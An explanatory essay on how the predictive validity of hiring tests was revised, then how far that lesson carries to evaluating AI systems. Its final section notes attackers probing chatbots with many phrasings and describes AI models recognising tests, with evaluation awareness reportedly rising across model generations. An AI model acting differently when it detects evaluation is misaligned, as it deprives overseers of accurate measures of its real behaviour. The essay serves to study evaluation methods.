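Range restriction occurs when the people in a study differ less from one another than the applicants an employer has to choose between. If a company hires only high scorers, the remaining differences in score are small and predict little, even if the test was very good at screening out weak applicants. Researchers correct for this with the formula

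corrected r = kr / √((k² − 1)r² + 1)

Here r is the measured correlation, and k is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If r is 0.25 and k is 1.5, the corrected validity is 0.36.

Researchers usually know k for only a few studies. They had taken it from studies of applicants and applied it to all the others, but about 80% of studies tested current employees. Those employees had been hired some other way, so their scores on the new test probably varied nearly as much as applicants' scores. In that case k is close to 1 and the correct figure is about 0.25, not 0.36. Sackett and colleagues therefore left out the correction where they had no sound basis for estimating k. Newer data also changed some of the estimates.

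| Test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
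| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The top four tests are all job-specific. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for sampling the work itself over measuring general traits, and for custom-designed tests over ready-made ones. A later meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century strengthened the case by putting the validity of general ability at only 0.23. One suggested reason is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so supervisors' ratings depend more on cooperation. An unchanged test can thus lose validity when the work changes.

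An employer can't tell from these averages which test to use. They come from different studies, not from trials of several tests on the same staff. The validity of structured interviews also ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings, so a badly designed interview could easily do worse than a standard ability test. Unstructured interviews come last in the table, even though an employer can tailor them as much as it likes. Applicants who have never done the job can't take a work sample or a job knowledge test.

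Employers can also combine tests. With the revised figures, six tests together have a validity of 0.61, which falls to 0.56 without the ability test. With the older figures, removing the ability test lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46. A general ability test therefore adds to the others, but much less than psychologists used to think.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) object to the revision in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, which describes conditions in which range restriction does matter in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can matter, for instance when an employer originally hired the top tenth of applicants on a very similar test, but think it implausible that the average study was like this. Other critics point to older reviews that found about the same amount of restriction in studies of employees and of applicants.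 On the 1998 figures, a general ability test did about as well as a work sample, so the size of the advantage that job-specific tests have depends partly on a statistical correction that experts still disagree about.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Psychologists could test the old belief, and later correct their own estimates, because they had records of how well people did their jobs. Individual studies were often too small to be conclusive, but they were informative when combined. AI companies could make a similar analysis possible by publishing test scores alongside failure rates after release, even for a few products each.

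AI safety researchers would find it harder than psychologists to get a clear answer, because almost every employee has a performance rating, while serious harm from an AI system is rare. A study of 50 employees has 50 outcomes to compare with test scores. A study of 50 chatbots might record one serious incident or none, so researchers would have to use more common failures, which may have different causes from the serious ones. Supervisors' ratings are also imperfect, but psychologists have measured how reliable they are and can correct for the error.

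AI systems can also change more than people usually do between the test and the outcome. Employees learn on the job, but a developer can replace a chatbot's model, instructions or tools overnight, or fix the faults found in testing, so an old score may no longer apply to the system in use.

AI models also face more determined attackers than most employees do. Supervisors mostly rate ordinary work, and few clerks deal with people who try thousands of phrasings until one makes them hand over a customer's file. The success of work samples is therefore a good argument for realistic tests of ordinary use, but much weaker evidence for red teaming, because a work sample contains typical tasks rather than a search for whatever would make the applicant fail.

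Job applicants always know they are being assessed, so an AI model's ability to recognize a test sets it apart from them less than it first appears. In *People “fake-good” on personality self-reports more strongly in a job context*, 231 people answered a personality questionnaire honestly and then again while trying to make a good impression. They exaggerated more when the aim was to get a job than when it was to get a date. Sackett and colleagues also distinguish a person's best performance, such as when a soldier repairs a radio in front of an examiner, from typical performance over months, which depends more on effort.

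Tests of people can predict performance even when applicants fake their answers, because validity measured on real applicants already includes the effect of faking. The same could be true of AI systems if evaluation awareness affected them all about equally. But OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in replayed coding tasks, so a test that predicted failures well for one generation of models might predict too few for the next.
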